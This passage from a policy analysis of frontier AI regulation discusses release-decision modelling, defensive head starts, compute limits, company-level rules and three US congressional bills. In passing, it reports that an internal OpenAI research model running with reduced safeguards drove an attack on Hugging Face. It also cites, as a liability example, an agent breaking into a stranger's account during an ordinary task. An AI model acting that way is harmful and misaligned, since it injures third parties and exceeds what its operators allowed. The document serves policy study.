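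Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, continued control in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These are shares of combinations, not probabilities. The share for continued control fell to 7.7% when Commey used narrower ranges of assumptions and rose to 32.3% with wider ones. The direction of the effects is more informative than these shares. Continued control came out best in only 2.5% of the cases with the least opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% of those with the most. Safeguards that experts can remove may still be worthwhile because they stop casual misusers.

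Commey calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule", because two equally capable models can warrant different release decisions, for example when one has close substitutes and the other has none. The second and third cases in the table differ in this way.

A critic could fairly object that the whole exercise uses invented inputs. Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. Commey responds by treating the list as a guide for release reviews. A developer that says withholding a model gains time should have to say which people it delays, for how long, and what defenders will have finished by then.

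The assumption that each group finds a substitute independently is harder to defend. If the usual substitute is a rival's published model, adversaries and defenders can download it on the same day, so withholding the first model delays both equally. Some difference remains because not everyone can run the model they download. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. At $4.50 per chip-hour, renting that many would cost about $290 an hour. A criminal group might pay that for an evening, but a small hospital could hardly pay it all year.

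### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, argued in 2025 for using the time before a capability spreads to build defences against it. On this view, a government can benefit from withholding a capability even if that only delays its spread.

Commey's model shows how demanding this is. If selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at a rate λ, and the public release follows after τ years, the probability that the defenders finish first is

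μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need about five months on average to be ready (μ = 2.5), adversaries need six to find a substitute for the model (λ = 2), and the developer publishes the model after six months. The defenders have a 50% chance of being ready in time. Extending the head start to a year raises this only to 55%, because adversaries may find a substitute in the meantime. Halving the time defenders need instead raises it to 69%. A government would therefore gain more from helping people repair their systems faster than from asking a developer to wait longer.

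In a less favourable example from Commey, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would do no better.

Some institutions for this work exist. Commey describes Gold Eagle, a clearing house that the White House announced on July 14, 2026. It collects software flaws found with AI, checks them, and passes them to government and infrastructure defenders. The announcement included no figures on how quickly the flaws were fixed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the US National Security Agency urged immediate action to upgrade cryptography after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Network owners will need to replace much of their equipment and software for this upgrade, so an early warning is valuable even if it gives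 few details.

Defenders may also need models that don't refuse their requests, as Hugging Face did when it investigated the attack on its systems. It later recommended that organisations keep a vetted model on their own machines for such emergencies. A capability-based trigger that left defenders with only the ordinary hosted version would delay them further and reduce their head start.

The main objection to relying on defence is that defenders may not use the time they have, as happened while consumer quadcopters were on sale but not yet armed. Defenders can at least repair software quickly. Vaccines and protective equipment can take years to develop or stockpile, so a delay of a few months would help much less against a biological threat. Toner's approach is still attractive because most defensive work helps against any attacker. A hospital that repairs its network benefits even if the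 feared model never appears or criminals use an ordinary one.

### Restraining whatever could become dangerous

Barnett doubts that governments can wait and adapt, and describes an international regime that would stop the training of dangerous models. Countries would ban training runs above a certain amount of computation, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and check one another's compliance. They would also restrict research that makes the limit less effective. People could keep using existing models, which Barnett does not consider catastrophically dangerous.

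The regime would cover systems that somebody could modify to cause a catastrophe, as well as those that somebody could modify to help build such a system. Barnett prefers to act before training because governments can't reliably get rid of a model afterwards. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and no known method would let one country prove to another that it had deleted them all.

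Barnett's position implies a very large L in the formula, since the possible harms include human extinction. Almost any difference between s and r then justifies a large cost. But s will be high only if all the countries able to train such a model take part. A country that restrained only its own companies would bear the cost of a capability-based trigger while others trained the model.

The training limit would also have to keep falling. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If 10²⁵ FLOP were the right limit today, in two years it would have to be about 10²⁴ at the slow rate and 3 × 10²¹ at the fast one. The second figure is less than O'Brien and colleagues used to train the small research models in their filtering experiments. This is why Barnett would also restrict some research, which is another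 drawback of the trigger.

Barnett gives the lack of a clear point of no return as a reason to act early, but that lack also makes it hard to justify any particular limit. A government could narrow the rule by borrowing the "readily converted" test from gun law and counting only quick, cheap modifications. However, this test would leave out what companies and states with plenty of time and money could do, and Barnett is worried about them too.

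Barnett's best reply is that governments can prepare for restraint without imposing it. They could find out where AI chips are, fit new ones with devices that report their location, and require companies to report what their models can do. Barnett thinks these steps would cost relatively little now and preserve a choice that governments may want later. This is a strong argument for tracking large stocks of chips, but tracking them would help less with cheap add-ons, because a person can fine-tune a published model with only a chip or two.

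### Regulating the company

A government could also regulate the organisation that builds the models, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend. Such a rule can cover the organisation's security, its tests and its internal use of unreleased models.

According to Commey, OpenAI's investigation found that the main driver of the attack on Hugging Face was a research model available only inside the company, which OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. Neither a trigger that applied only at public release nor a rule that applied only to customers would have come into force. A rule about how a company isolates its own tests could have applied from the start.

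The hard part is deciding which companies to cover. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress published in June 2026, used revenue as the test. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a company needed gross revenue of more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer. ArcaMax reports that developers with more than $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks.

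A revenue threshold spares small firms from paperwork, and officials can check it in a company's accounts. But a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. A threshold based on spending on AI research and computing would cover such a start-up. No practical threshold of either kind will cover a person who converts a downloaded model at home, because one low enough to do so would also cover most software companies.

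Supporters can reply that the large developer is the last organisation able to prevent many of those conversions, because it can test a model with add-ons before publishing the weights. Regulating the company is then a way to enforce a capability-based trigger, and it also lets inspectors see how the company ran the tests. Once the weights are public, inspecting the company can only help with its next model.

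### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three substantial proposals to regulate advanced AI, none of which is law. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
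|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government tests before internal or external deployment, and compliance with government standards |
| Position in early December 2026 | Revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Introduced by Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

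The original FRONTIER Act drew an unusually clear line between the two kinds of trigger. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill on July 23 in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, it would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but generally left the deployment and use of AI to the states. The bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment. The earlier discussion draft made a similar division because, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it did not apply after deployment.

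That division fits a hosted model sold to a hospital, because the federal government can test the model and the state can decide what the hospital may do with it. It fits a cheap modification less well, because fine-tuning a published model is both a little development and a step towards using it. If neither government is clearly responsible for the modified copy, each can leave it to the other. The revised FRONTIER Act and the two newer proposals would all let stronger state laws stand, which reduces the risk of a gap but could subject one modification to several sets of rules.

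Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, is mainly useful for downloadable models, because officials could tighten the conditions on a hosted model later. Two models with the same score might therefore need different treatment, depending on whether their developers plan to publish the weights.

The SAFE AI Act combines the two triggers most thoroughly. Its tests before internal deployment could have covered the research model that attacked Hugging Face. The Act would also let the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities or the resources it uses to develop them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These limits would apply before any model reached a dangerous threshold.

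The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their deployed models take against third parties. This rule suits agents well. If an agent with a browser and a password breaks into a stranger's account while doing an ordinary task, the victim can sue the developer without showing which tool made the break-in possible. The rule suits deliberate conversion less well, because when a criminal fine-tunes a model to attack a bank, the attack is what the user intended.

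Each bill's coverage of modified models depends on how it defines a model and its developer. A federal law could follow California's SB 1047 and hold the original developer responsible for cheaply fine-tuned copies, or follow the EU's guidelines, under which few modifications create new duties.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent evaluations before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to this. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act's approach worry that fixed standards would soon be out of date. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the independent verification advocacy group Fathom, argues for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. Competing verifiers might adopt new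 scaffolds sooner than a government office would. They might also compete by being lenient with the companies that hire them, unless the government checks their work.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar proposal from OpenAI, points out that a requirement for pre-release tests is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to run them. The institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, because there are roughly five frontier laboratories to cover. Testing a model with add-ons would take more staff and computing power than a single run of the bare model. If CAISI fell behind, it would have to delay harmless models, which raises B in the formula, or approve some models without proper tests, which lowers s.

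Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind the best hosted models, people could download models as capable as the best hosted ones at the time of passage 11 to 14 months before those measures began. The bill's emergency powers would be available almost immediately. Jacobs describes them as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). For an open-weight model, such an order would have to reach the developer before publication.
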